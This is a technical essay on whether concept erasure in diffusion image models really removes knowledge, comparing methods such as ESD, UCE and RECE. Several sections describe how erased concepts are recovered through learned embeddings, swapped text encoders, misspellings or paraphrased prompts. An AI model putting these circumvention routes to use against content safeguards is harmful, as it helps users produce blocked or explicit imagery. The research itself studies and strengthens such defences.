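# Whether blocking a concept at a model's input removes the model's knowledge of it

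## How text steers an image model, and what removing a concept could mean

Concept erasure means changing a trained image model so that it no longer generates a chosen object, artistic style, person or kind of content. Developers turned to it because image models learn from enormous collections of web pictures, and retraining a large model without the unwanted ones is very expensive. Most erasure methods change how the model responds to text that names the concept.

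An experiment with the word "church" shows why that might not be enough. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) erased "church" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open text-to-image model. They used Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a fine-tuning method introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). When the edited model was asked for a photo of a church, an image classifier recognised one in 0.8% of 500 pictures, compared with 79.6% for the unedited model. The team then replaced the word with a vector that an optimiser had found from example pictures of churches, and the edited model's figure rose to 87.4% with no change to its weights.

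So the edited model drew churches at least as readily as the original, as long as the prompt didn't use the word. The knowledge may have been in the model all along, or the example pictures may have put some of it back through the vector. Telling which requires some understanding of how such a model works and a decision about what "removed" should mean.

### The parts of the model

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Its first component is an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image $x$ into a latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, a much smaller grid of numbers, and the decoder turns the latent back into an image, $\mathcal{D}(z) \approx x$. The autoencoder drops fine detail that the eye hardly notices and takes no text. It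 will presumably compress and restore a photograph of a church whatever has been erased elsewhere in the model, so its ability to reproduce the photograph is no evidence about the rest of the model.

Everything else happens on latents. A noise schedule, a fixed list of small variances $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_T$, determines how much noise each step of training mixes in. Nobody has to add the noise step by step. With $\alpha_t = 1 - \beta_t$ and $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product of $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_t$, a formula from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) jumps straight to any step:

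$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

At small $t$ the latent is nearly all picture, and at $t = T$ nearly all noise.

The denoiser, in Stable Diffusion a convolutional network of the U-Net type, receives the noisy latent $z_t$, the step $t$ and a text condition $c$, and predicts the noise $\epsilon$. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction:

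$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z_0, c, \epsilon, t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\,\right].$$

To make a picture, the program starts from random noise, uses the denoiser to predict the noise, subtracts part of that prediction and repeats, often for about 50 steps. The decoder then turns the final latent into an image. Most of the model's knowledge of how things look must be in the denoiser's weights, because predicting the noise over a half-visible steeple requires some knowledge of what steeples look like.

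The condition $c$ comes from a text encoder, which turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word or piece of a word. Stable Diffusion uses the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Those vectors reach the denoiser through cross-attention layers, which compute

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \quad K = W_K\,c, \quad V = W_V\,c, \quad \text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V,$$

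where $\varphi(z_t)$ stands for the denoiser's own intermediate features and $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Each position in the picture yields a query, each text vector yields a key and a value, and the match between query and key decides how much of that value flows into that position. Text therefore enters through two sets of matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$. This makes them an obvious place to block a concept, and Gandikota and colleagues call the cross-attention parameters "a gateway to the prompt". They also compared two similar generated pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word. Self-attention, which relates parts of the picture to each other, helped to form the car in both. It is a single illustration, but it suggests that a good deal of what the model knows about cars lies behind the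 gateway.

Newer models do not have this layout. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, describe a move from U-Nets to transformers that keep text and image in two streams, such as Flux, and then to single-stream transformers such as Z-Image, which join text and image tokens into one sequence and apply the same $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ to both. According to *EraseAnything++* (2026), Flux already lacks a separate cross-attention layer, so edits designed for Stable Diffusion do not carry over directly. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Z-Image's shared matrices the older way, its pictures collapsed into noise. They fixed this by adding a weight update that applies only to text tokens, while image tokens keep using the original weights. The update provides the separate control over text that the architecture no longer supplies.

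### Guidance and the score

A plain conditional prediction follows the prompt only loosely. The usual cure is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replace the condition with an empty token $\varnothing$ at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a condition. In a text-to-image model the empty token is the null prompt. When generating, the program computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

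$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big], \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

Gandikota and colleagues set $\alpha = 7.5$ for their image-quality tests, which multiplies the prompt's effect on each step by seven and a half.

Suppose an edit makes the prediction for "church" equal to the prediction for the null prompt. The bracket is then zero, and no value of $\alpha$ will bring a church back through that word. The model still draws a picture, usually a coherent one of something else. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, point out that an unedited model does much the same when prompted with a meaningless string of letters. We would therefore expect a coherent picture without a church whether the model has lost the concept or only the word's link to it.

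A little probability theory makes this sharper. The score of a distribution is the gradient $\nabla_{z} \log p(z)$, the direction in which a noisy latent becomes more probable. A trained denoiser estimates the score up to sign and scale, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t) \approx -\sigma_t \nabla \log p(z_t)$, with $\sigma_t$ the noise level. Bayes' rule gives $p(z_t \mid c) = p(z_t)\,p(c \mid z_t)/p(c)$. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to $z_t$ removes $p(c)$, which does not depend on the picture, and leaves

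$$\nabla \log p(z_t \mid c) = \nabla \log p(z_t) + \nabla \log p(c \mid z_t).$$

The unconditional score $\nabla \log p(z_t)$ pulls the latent towards pictures in general, including churches, while the classifier term $\nabla \log p(c \mid z_t)$ pulls it towards pictures that fit the condition. The difference between the two predictions in the guidance formula equals the classifier term times $-\sigma_t$, which is why Ho and Salimans speak of an implicit classifier. They caution that this identity holds for exact scores, and that the difference between two neural network outputs need not be the gradient of any classifier.

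Even as an approximation, the identity shows that a text-side edit may cancel the classifier term for the word "church" and barely change the unconditional score. Some methods are designed to do this. The training objective in *Z-Erase* penalises any change in the prediction under the null prompt, which protects the rest of the model's output. But the classifier term need not come from text. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, used the identity to steer a single unconditional model towards chosen classes, and to make it fill holes in pictures and colour grey ones, without retraining it. Whether this also works on a model after erasure has to be tested by experiment.

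### Where information and change can enter

The prompt is one of several places where a user, or anyone running the model, can add information or change the computation. The table lists these places.

| Entry point | What goes in | How it relates to the text path |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A string of words | Meets the word filter, the text encoder and the text matrices |
| Embedding | A vector among the text vectors, with no word behind it | Skips any word filter, but still meets the text matrices |
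| Reference image | Features of a picture, a layout or a map | Depends on the design |
| Starting latent | The noise, or half-noised picture, from which denoising begins | Skips it |
| Mask | The visible part of a picture around a hole that the model must fill | Skips it |
| Sampler | The rule that turns each prediction into the next latent, with its added noise, guidance scale and any outside gradient | Skips it |
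| Activations | Intermediate values that the running program can overwrite | Can override it |
| Weights | New or altered parameters | Can replace it |

The reference image may or may not enter the model by the same path as text, because Rombach and colleagues designed cross-attention to accept many kinds of conditions, including layouts of boxes as well as sentences. They also offered a second mechanism, which joins the condition directly to the latent and bypasses cross-attention. A check on text alone therefore falls well short of complete mediation, the security engineering rule that every access must be checked.

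A model's resistance to one method of recovering a concept is also a poor guide to its resistance to another. Lu and colleagues tried to recover concepts with learned embeddings, masked images, latents that the original model had partly denoised, and extra noise in the sampler. They edited one model with "task vectors", which shift all the denoiser's weights away from the concept. It resisted learned embeddings well, but when given Van Gogh's *Starry Night* with a piece missing, it still filled the gap with a recognisable version.

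Which of these places a user can reach depends on how the developer offers the model. A website may accept only a prompt, or it may also have an upload button and an editing brush. Someone who has downloaded the weights can reach all eight.

### Four standards for "removed"

Researchers disagree about erasure partly because they disagree about what would count as success. Separating four standards is useful because researchers sometimes claim to have met one when they tested a different one.

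1. The prompt standard: ordinary prompts for the concept fail to produce it.
2. The fixed-weights standard: no input of any kind produces it, as long as the weights stay as they are.
3. The relearning standard: restoring the concept costs as much as teaching it to a comparable model that never saw it.
4. The retraining standard: nobody can tell the model from one trained without the concept's data.

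The prompt standard is the field's working definition. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, define the goal by the model's outputs: when a prompt names the erased concept, the model must not return an image typical of it. By this measure erasure works fairly well. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten object classes one at a time, and the average rate at which a classifier recognised the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested three methods on everyday objects and animals and saw the rate fall from 96.1% to between 15.0% and 26.5%.

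Some concepts were removed less completely than the averages suggest. In Gandikota and colleagues' own test, "church" fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because training had removed the crosses and left the buildings. Pham and colleagues measured 0.8% after running the same method. The two tests might have used different variants of ESD, since one variant trains the cross-attention layers and another trains the remaining layers. What counts as an "ordinary" prompt can also vary. Jiang and colleagues removed the Eiffel Tower from Z-Image's pictures by zeroing the attention to its name, but the tower reappeared when the name was misspelled as "Eiffle".

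Still, many people could reasonably settle for the prompt standard. A company that runs a model on its own servers and only lets users type prompts has already closed the other entry points. An illustrator may object mainly to strangers using their name as a style command. A stricter standard also has a drawback, because Lu and colleagues found that the methods most resistant to a search for working inputs tended to do more damage to unrelated concepts. A classifier recognised unrelated concepts 52.2% of the time after gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept less likely. The figure was 75.0% after Unified Concept Editing, which rewrites the text matrices with a closed formula.

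Pham and colleagues judge erasure by the fixed-weights standard. They assume an adversary who has the weights, example pictures and a fair amount of computing power, and who knows the erasure method. The adversary may not alter the model, because fine-tuning on enough examples would trivially restore the concept. Lu and colleagues describe a similar ideal, in which the model no longer generates the concept "under any circumstances" and keeps no residual knowledge of it. In practice, this standard is much harder to meet than the prompt standard. In *M-ErasureBench*, the same kinds of erased model that mostly failed to produce the concept from plain prompts reproduced it more than 90% of the time in some tests with other inputs and full access to the model.

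However, no image model could meet the fixed-weights standard if we read it literally. A sampler that adds random noise at every step could produce something close to any picture, even if only rarely, and a starting latent may already contain most of a church. Tests can show only that a model fails the standard, because there is always another input to try. The standard makes sense only if we also measure how often the same input produces the concept in a model that cannot know it.

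The relearning standard has such a comparison built in. It matters most to anyone who publishes weights, since the people who download them can train them further. No erasure can stop a capable model from learning what a church is from enough photographs, so it is more useful to ask how much less training the erased model needs than a model that never knew the concept. The nearest idea in recent work is "erasure persistence", which *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) defines as the ability to keep a concept suppressed through later fine-tuning. It received little attention in earlier methods. Persistence alone doesn't include the comparison with a model that never knew the concept. If an erased model could generate churches again after training on a hundred pictures, that would be strong evidence that knowledge remained if a model that never knew churches needed ten thousand, but not if it also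 needed a hundred.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the retraining standard to the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Machine-learning researchers often take that right to cover trained models as well as stored records, though this reading is open to dispute. Researchers in machine unlearning, the study of how to remove training data's influence from a model, commonly treat retraining from scratch as the "gold standard". It suits a person who wants their photographs to have had no effect on the model, and who may not much care what the model can draw. But retraining on request takes too much computing to be practical. Gandikota and colleagues put the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0, on a collection filtered to remove explicit images, at 150,000 GPU-hours.

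A model can meet the retraining standard and still fail the prompt standard, so the other three standards are not just weaker versions of retraining. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without a single copyrighted picture of Spider-Man might still draw something that looks like him, because generative models generalise beyond their data. Filtering is also imperfect. On one set of 4,703 test prompts, Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, still produced 417 explicit images, against 796 for version 1.4. It can also be hard to decide which data to leave out. One person's photographs can be listed file by file, but removing "church" might mean leaving out every picture with that word in its caption, or every street scene with a spire in the background. Gandikota and colleagues distinguish their aim from unlearning because a model may have learned a concept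 from "a large and unknown subset" of its training data.

### Permanent removal or input filtering

The dispute began when Gandikota and colleagues presented ESD as a permanent alternative to the safeguards common in early 2023. Open image models then relied on filters on the finished picture and adjustments to the sampling process, which anyone with the code could switch off. ESD, they wrote, "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". This was right in a narrow sense, because an edit to the weights leaves no separate filter to delete. But they also concluded that developers could safely distribute the edited weights. People who download a model can use every entry point in the table, so supporting that conclusion would take something close to the relearning standard, whereas the experiments behind it used text prompts.

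Pham and colleagues replied later that year. They examined seven methods and proposed that these may actually perform "some form of input filtering", so that the concept stays in the model and erasure changes which text vectors lead to it. This is true almost by definition for two of the methods, negative prompting and Safe Latent Diffusion, because they adjust the sampling process and never alter the weights. The hypothesis is a more substantive claim about the other five, which do alter the weights, in some cases through training that could change weights deep in the denoiser.

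A church that reappears is good evidence against the strong claim but weaker evidence for the filtering hypothesis, because an edit might damage the model's knowledge of churches and still leave enough for a well-chosen vector to produce one. Lu and colleagues, whose team includes authors from both sides of the exchange, later replaced the single hypothesis with two mechanisms. In "guidance-based avoidance", the model steers away from a concept it still holds, and in "destruction-based removal", the concept becomes unlikely. They placed ESD and Unified Concept Editing nearer to avoidance and gradient ascent nearer to destruction, and conceded that some methods fit neither description well. The filtering hypothesis can be tested inside the network. If it is right, the edit should change how the model handles the concept's text vectors but leave its prediction under the null prompt close to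 what it was before.

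## What changes inside the model when a concept is blocked on the text side

Part of that test needs no experiment for several methods. A method that trains only the text encoder leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged, so the denoiser must respond to any given text vector exactly as it did before, even if the pictures look different. We can therefore follow a prompt from the keyboard to the denoiser and check which numbers change at each point where someone has tried to block a concept. Here, "gate" means any such block, whether it is a separate filter or an edit to the weights.

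### Filters, instructions and negative prompts

The outermost filter is a separate program that checks the prompt before it reaches the text encoder. Some of these programs do much more than match banned words. Kim and Qi's survey includes GuardT2I, which uses a language model to detect prompts written to get past a filter, and ORES, which uses one to rewrite unsafe prompts. Neither changes the image model's weights, so anyone who can run the model without the filter has the original model.

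A still simpler idea is to ask the model to forget a concept. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, tested this by putting the request at the start of a prompt for a picture of the concept. For ten concepts, they measured the cosine similarity between the prompt's CLIP vector and the vector for a plain description of the concept (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). The request lowered the similarity by 0.045 on average, while deleting the concept's words lowered it by 0.241. The average change in the finished pictures was close to zero, and the concept's words kept nearly all of their share of cross-attention.

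That prompt contradicts itself, but the team also tried one that doesn't. They asked Stable Diffusion XL for a picture that used nothing associated with Van Gogh, and the model still produced something associated with him. CLIP learned from captions, which mostly mention what a picture contains, so it probably got little practice with negation.

Negative prompts do work to some extent, because they use arithmetic instead of grammar. The program puts the unwanted text $n$ where the null prompt stood in the guidance formula:

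$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, n) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, n)\big].$$

With "church" as $n$, every step moves the latent away from the model's prediction for a church. No weights change here either. The method depends on the knowledge it suppresses, since a model that could not predict churches would have no useful prediction to move away from.

### Editing the text vectors

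A program can also try to block a concept by altering the text encoder's output. Removing the vector for the concept's word is not enough, because the encoder's attention layers mix information between words. In *CE-SDWV*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) removed a concept word's vector from an encoded prompt, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 still drew the concept. Some of the information had spread to the vectors of neighbouring words and of the marker that ends the prompt.

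Their method tries to find the concept wherever it has spread. A language model lists words for the concept, adds synonyms and writes sentences around them. The text encoder turns the sentences into vectors, and the program stacks the relevant ones into a large matrix. A singular value decomposition then finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the matrix. Tu and colleagues hypothesise that these directions represent the concept. Write $B$ for a matrix whose columns are those directions, at right angles to each other and of length one. For each vector $c$ in a new prompt, the program removes the part that lies along them, which comes to roughly

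$$c' = c - BB^\top c.$$

It treats every vector in the prompt this way, so it doesn't need to know which word is to blame.

Stripped vectors give poorer detail in the rest of the picture. To repair this, Tu and colleagues' program adjusts the vectors during sampling until the denoiser's prediction comes closer to the one it makes for the original prompt, which still includes the concept and serves as the reference for good detail. That adjustment alone would bring the concept back, so the program removes from each update any component along $B$. All the weights stay the same, and code that runs between the text encoder and the denoiser keeps the concept out of the picture.

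### Editing the text encoder

A concept can also be blocked in the text encoder's weights. CLIP's text encoder is a stack of transformer blocks, and earlier work had traced visual attributes such as style to the first block. Diff-QuickFix used this finding to rewrite a single matrix in that block, so that the encoding of "Van Gogh", for example, would move closer to that of "painting". Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, found that the first block was a good place to edit but that its own output was a poor target. When they pushed that output towards random vectors, the rate of explicit images on a set of prompts for such content fell from 24.81% to 0.75%, but the match between ordinary captions and their pictures also fell, from 0.310 to 0.187 on a CLIP-based score. Early blocks seem to hold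 features that many concepts share, so scrambling them also damages unrelated concepts.

Their own method, HiRM, separates the place of the edit from the place of the target. It trains the first block only, but measures success at the last one, where the meaning of the whole prompt has come together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert h_t^{(L)} - s\,r_t \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $h_t^{(L)}$ is the last block's vector for token $t$ in a prompt that mentions the concept, $r_t$ is the vector it should resemble, and $s$ sets the strength. The vector $r_t$ is random in one version and comes from a broader category in the other, again "painting" for "Van Gogh". The error passes back through the middle blocks without changing them, and the first block learns an adjustment that makes the last block's vector resemble $r_t$.

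HiRM leaves the U-Net unchanged, which Lee and colleagues present as an advantage. When they moved the edited text encoder into Flux, and into versions of Stable Diffusion that users had customised with adapters, it suppressed the concept without further training, which is useful for a developer with many models to patch. But the edit only breaks the link between the words and the vector. The old vector for "Van Gogh" still has the same effect on the denoiser, so anyone who pairs that denoiser with an unedited copy of CLIP restores the original model.

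Erasing a concept in the text encoder can make a model very resistant to adversarial prompts, even though the edit is far from the model's image knowledge. AdvUnlearn, a method that trains against such prompts, can edit either the text encoder or the denoiser (the U-Net). According to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), AdvUnlearn's developers compared layers in both and got the best resistance from the text encoder. This makes sense because every prompt has to go through the encoder, however it is worded. It also means we can learn little about the denoiser from testing prompts, since the most resistant edit left the denoiser unchanged.

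### Editing cross-attention

Cross-attention belongs to the denoiser, so edits there do change the image network, though only where text enters it. ESD-x, the version of ESD that trains the cross-attention layers, takes the idea behind negative prompts and builds it into the weights. Gandikota and colleagues begin with a distribution of pictures in which anything that fits the concept $c$ becomes less likely:

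$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}},$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. Taking logarithms and gradients turns the division into a subtraction of the classifier term. Replacing that term with the difference between the model's two predictions gives the training target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing)\big].$$

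Training needs no photographs because the model being trained produces half-finished pictures from the concept's name. An unchanged copy of the original model supplies both predictions on the right-hand side, and the optimiser adjusts the trained model's weights until the left-hand side matches.

The first formula has no prompt, which suggests that churches should become rare in general, but the second applies only to the prediction under the prompt $c$ and doesn't require the prediction under the null prompt to change. The second formula's target also contains the direction towards churches, with its sign reversed. A network that matched this target perfectly would have to compute that direction for every noisy latent, so it would need to keep much of its knowledge of churches to avoid drawing them.

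Guidance then strengthens the avoidance. If $u$ is the null prediction and $d$ is the bracketed difference, the original model's guided prediction for "church" is $u + \alpha d$. If training succeeds and $u$ stays the same, the edited model's guided prediction is $u - \alpha\eta d$. At the usual $\alpha = 7.5$ with $\eta = 1$, naming a church therefore moves the latent away from churches with the same strength that it moved it towards them in the original model.

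Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes fewer weights and needs no training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit only $W_K$ and $W_V$. They choose a set $E$ of concepts to erase, a substitute $c_i^*$ for each (such as "art" for an artist's name) and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve. The new matrix should treat each erased concept as the old one treated its substitute, and treat each preserved concept as before. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the objective with a third term that discourages change in general:

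$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E}\lVert Wc_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\rVert^2 + \lambda_1\sum_{c_j \in P}\lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2 + \lambda_2\lVert W - W^{\text{old}}\rVert^2.$$

This is a least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution:

$$W = W^{\text{old}}M, \qquad M = \Big(\sum_E c_i^*c_i^\top + \lambda_1\sum_P c_jc_j^\top + \lambda_2 I\Big)\Big(\sum_E c_ic_i^\top + \lambda_1\sum_P c_jc_j^\top + \lambda_2 I\Big)^{-1}.$$

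The last term in each bracket also guarantees that the second bracket has an inverse, as *Empty SPACE* (2026) points out.

The whole edit takes less than a minute. When Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase 100 artists at once, the quality of pictures from ordinary captions barely changed. The Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated pictures resemble real ones more closely, rose from 14.49 to 15.09, but with 500 artists erased it was 72.40. ESD-x and UCE are still standard baselines. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses both, with 200 training steps per request for ESD-x and a single update for UCE. Among newer closed-form methods, the one in *Closed Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) takes a few seconds and also works on Flux.

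The factor $M$ depends only on text vectors, so the same $M$ multiplies every key and value matrix that UCE edits. UCE therefore has the same effect as leaving those matrices unchanged and passing every text vector through $M$ first. This amounts to putting a filter in front of the denoiser, which is very nearly what Pham and colleagues proposed.

### An illustration in two dimensions

Whether such a filter closes the text path depends on whether $M$ has an inverse. A toy example makes this visible. It is an illustration with two-number vectors, whereas the text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 numbers. Take a single erased concept $c$ with substitute $a$, and edit the matrix by the rule

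$$W' = W\big(I + (a - c)k^\top\big),$$

where $k$ is a vector that picks out the inputs to change. UCE's formula reduces to this, with $k = c$, when $c$ has length one, there are no preserved concepts and $\lambda_2$ shrinks to zero.

Let $W = I$, so that before the edit each vector simply comes out as itself, and let $c = k = (1, 0)$. Suppose the substitute is fairly similar to the concept, at an angle of 60 degrees: $a = (0.5, 0.866)$. Then

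$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.866 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W'c = a.$$

The edit has worked in the sense that the concept's old vector now gives the substitute. But a different input, $3c - 2a$, which is $(2, -1.73)$, now gives the original concept. Its first output is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ and its second is $0.866 \times 2 - 1.73 = 0$, which makes $(1, 0)$. The denoiser receives exactly what it used to receive for "church", and since nothing else in it has changed, it responds as it did before the edit.

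The new address is further out than the old one, with a length of about 2.6 instead of 1, and the distance grows as the substitute becomes less similar. At 80 degrees the length is about 8, and at 89 degrees about 81. At 90 degrees, with $a = (0, 1)$, the address disappears:

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Whatever goes in, the first output is zero. The matrix is singular, meaning that it has no inverse, and no text vector yields $c$.

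In theory, a text-side edit can leave no input vector that produces $c$. The practical formula rarely does this, because the term that discourages change also tends to keep $M$ invertible, so some input still produces $c$. In the example with the perpendicular substitute, setting $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ means that the input $(11, -10)$ gives $c$ again. An ordinary prompt might never produce such a vector, because the text encoder determines which vectors prompts can reach, but someone who can set the vector directly isn't limited in this way.

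Blocking a concept this way also affects related concepts. The edit shifts every input $x$ by $(a - c)$ times its overlap with $c$, so a vector at right angles to "church" stays the same, but one for "chapel" or "steeple" also moves. UCE uses a set of preserved concepts to limit this effect.

The singular matrix guarantees that the denoiser never again receives the exact keys and values that "church" once produced, but the denoiser may still draw a church in response to others. The edit also leaves the rest of the denoiser unchanged, including the layers that relate one part of a picture to another and the convolutions that turn a noisy patch into stonework.

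### Erasing the new addresses

Gong and colleagues built a method around this weakness. After a UCE edit, their method, RECE, looks for a vector $c'$ that has the same effect on the new matrices as the concept had on the old ones:

$$\min_{c'} \sum_i \lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c' - W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert c'\rVert^2,$$

with the sum running over all the key and value matrices. This too has an exact solution. RECE then erases $c'$ with the UCE formula, looks for the next vector and repeats. The whole process takes about three seconds.

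The search succeeded on UCE models, as expected from the algebra. The same $M$ multiplies all the matrices, so if $M$ has an inverse, a single vector can match every key and value. Gong and colleagues conclude that UCE's erasure is incomplete. That is certainly true of the text path, but the search provides little evidence about the denoiser's image knowledge, which UCE was never claimed to alter outside $W_K$ and $W_V$.

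The team added the second term in the formula after a first attempt without it failed. When they erased the best-matching vectors, the model lost much of its ability to draw unrelated things. A vector of length zero would need no edit and do no harm, so they used the second term to favor shorter vectors, even if these matched slightly less well. With this change the damage was modest, and the match between ordinary captions and pictures fell only from 31.26 to 30.95. On 4,703 test prompts, a detector for explicit content flagged 646 items in the original model's output, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE.

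RECE clearly improves on UCE against prompts, but repeating the edit can't, in principle, remove every embedding that produces the concept. Each round multiplies the matrices by another factor of the same kind, and a product of invertible matrices is invertible, so some such embedding always remains unless a round happens to produce a singular matrix. The extra rounds may move the remaining embeddings to where neither prompts nor searches are likely to find them.

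### Changing the rest of the denoiser

ESD-u uses the same training target as ESD-x, but it freezes the cross-attention layers, the only ones ESD-x trains, and trains the rest of the U-Net, including self-attention and the convolutions. Later papers sometimes describe ESD-u incorrectly, which matters when comparing results. The UCE paper describes it as training only the cross-attention layers, and *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* describes it as training all parameters.

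The choice of layers affects how far the erasure spreads. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh with ESD-x, his style vanished from images whose prompts named him, and other artists' styles stayed much the same. ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from images in other artists' styles. They therefore recommended ESD-x for named styles, and ESD-u for objects and for content that should disappear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

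This spillover is evidence that ESD-u affects something that the text-side methods don't. Other artists' names have their own text vectors, and ESD-u left the matrices that process them untouched, so the change in those pictures must come from further inside the model. But this falls far short of showing that the model has lost the concept. The training target still concerns only the prediction under the concept's name. Any change in the null prediction is a side effect of sharing weights with the prediction being trained, and the target gives no reason to expect churches or sunflowers to become rare in pictures generated from the null prediction.

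### Steering away from a concept or making it unlikely

Where an edit is made is therefore a separate question from what it does to the model's knowledge. Lu and colleagues address the second question by distinguishing avoidance from destruction, which correspond to the two terms of the score. Avoidance changes the classifier term and may leave the unconditional score much as it was. Destruction changes the unconditional score instead. The word "church" would still pull in the old direction, but few pictures there would be probable under the model.

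Lu and colleagues compared seven methods on this basis: ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, RECE, gradient ascent, task vectors, and STEREO, which searches for prompts that still produce a concept and then trains the model against them. They applied these to 13 concepts (ten objects and three art styles) and generated more than 100,000 images. They tried several ways to bring the concepts back, and also tracked how the concepts disappeared by saving each model at increasing strengths of erasure and prompting every version with the concept's name. With gradient ascent and task vectors, Van Gogh's style decayed gradually. With both forms of ESD, a variety of other images replaced it more abruptly, as we would expect if the name no longer guided the model toward anything in particular.

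ESD-u therefore behaved like ESD-x, although the two methods train entirely different layers. This counts against the simple rule that an edit hides a concept if it is made where text enters the image model and destroys it if made elsewhere. The training objective seems to matter at least as much as the location of the edit. Lu and colleagues concluded that most existing techniques rely on avoidance.

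None of this is visible from ordinary prompts. When a prompt named an erased concept, a classifier recognised the concept in 0% to 4.4% of the pictures, depending on the erasure method. Gradient ascent and UCE both pass this test.

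## Learned embeddings in place of words

Gradient ascent and UCE give very different results when a learned vector replaces the concept's name. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the classifier then recognised the concept in 0.6% of pictures after gradient ascent and in 71.2% after UCE. The vector came from textual inversion, which also brought back the church in Pham and colleagues' experiment.

### How textual inversion works

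In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) wanted to let people put their own cat or favourite toy into generated pictures. A particular object, such as a teapot, is hard to describe well enough for a model to redraw it, so they looked for a vector to use in place of a description.

Before its transformer layers do any work, the text encoder looks up a stored vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt. Gal and colleagues add a made-up word, $S_*$, whose vector $v$ can take any value. They collect three to five pictures of the object, add noise to them, and have the model predict that noise under prompts such as "A photo of $S_*$". An optimiser adjusts $v$ to make the predictions more accurate:

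$$v_* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_{z_0, \epsilon, t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(v)) \rVert^2\,\right],$$

where $c(v)$ is the encoder's output for a prompt containing $v$. This is the same objective that trained the model in the first place, except that all the weights now stay fixed and only $v$ changes.

The learned vector behaves much like a word. Gal and colleagues could ask for an oil painting of $S_*$ or a photograph of it on a beach, and could generate pictures of a learned bowl holding food. The vector also captured details that human captions missed, such as the teapot's colour pattern. The model had presumably never seen that teapot, so a single vector can carry a lot of information from the example pictures. This is useful for personalising pictures but complicates using the technique to test what a model already knows.

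### Why an edit can miss the vector

The made-up word isn't on any filter's list. Its vector still has to pass through any edited weights, but ESD and UCE target their edits at particular names, and UCE is designed to leave the response to other vectors mostly unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, we could use a little algebra to find another input that produced the concept. Textual inversion can find such an input by gradually adjusting a vector, without any formula for the edit.

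Ordinary language sometimes gets past an edit too. In *Receler*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023) erased ten everyday classes one at a time and had ChatGPT write 50 paraphrased prompts for each, such as a description of a stealth bomber for "airplane". After erasure with UCE, a detector found the erased class in 17.1% of pictures from plain prompts and 42.4% of pictures from paraphrases. In Huang and colleagues' view, editing the key and value matrices detaches particular words, so a model that no longer responds to "car" may still draw a jeep.

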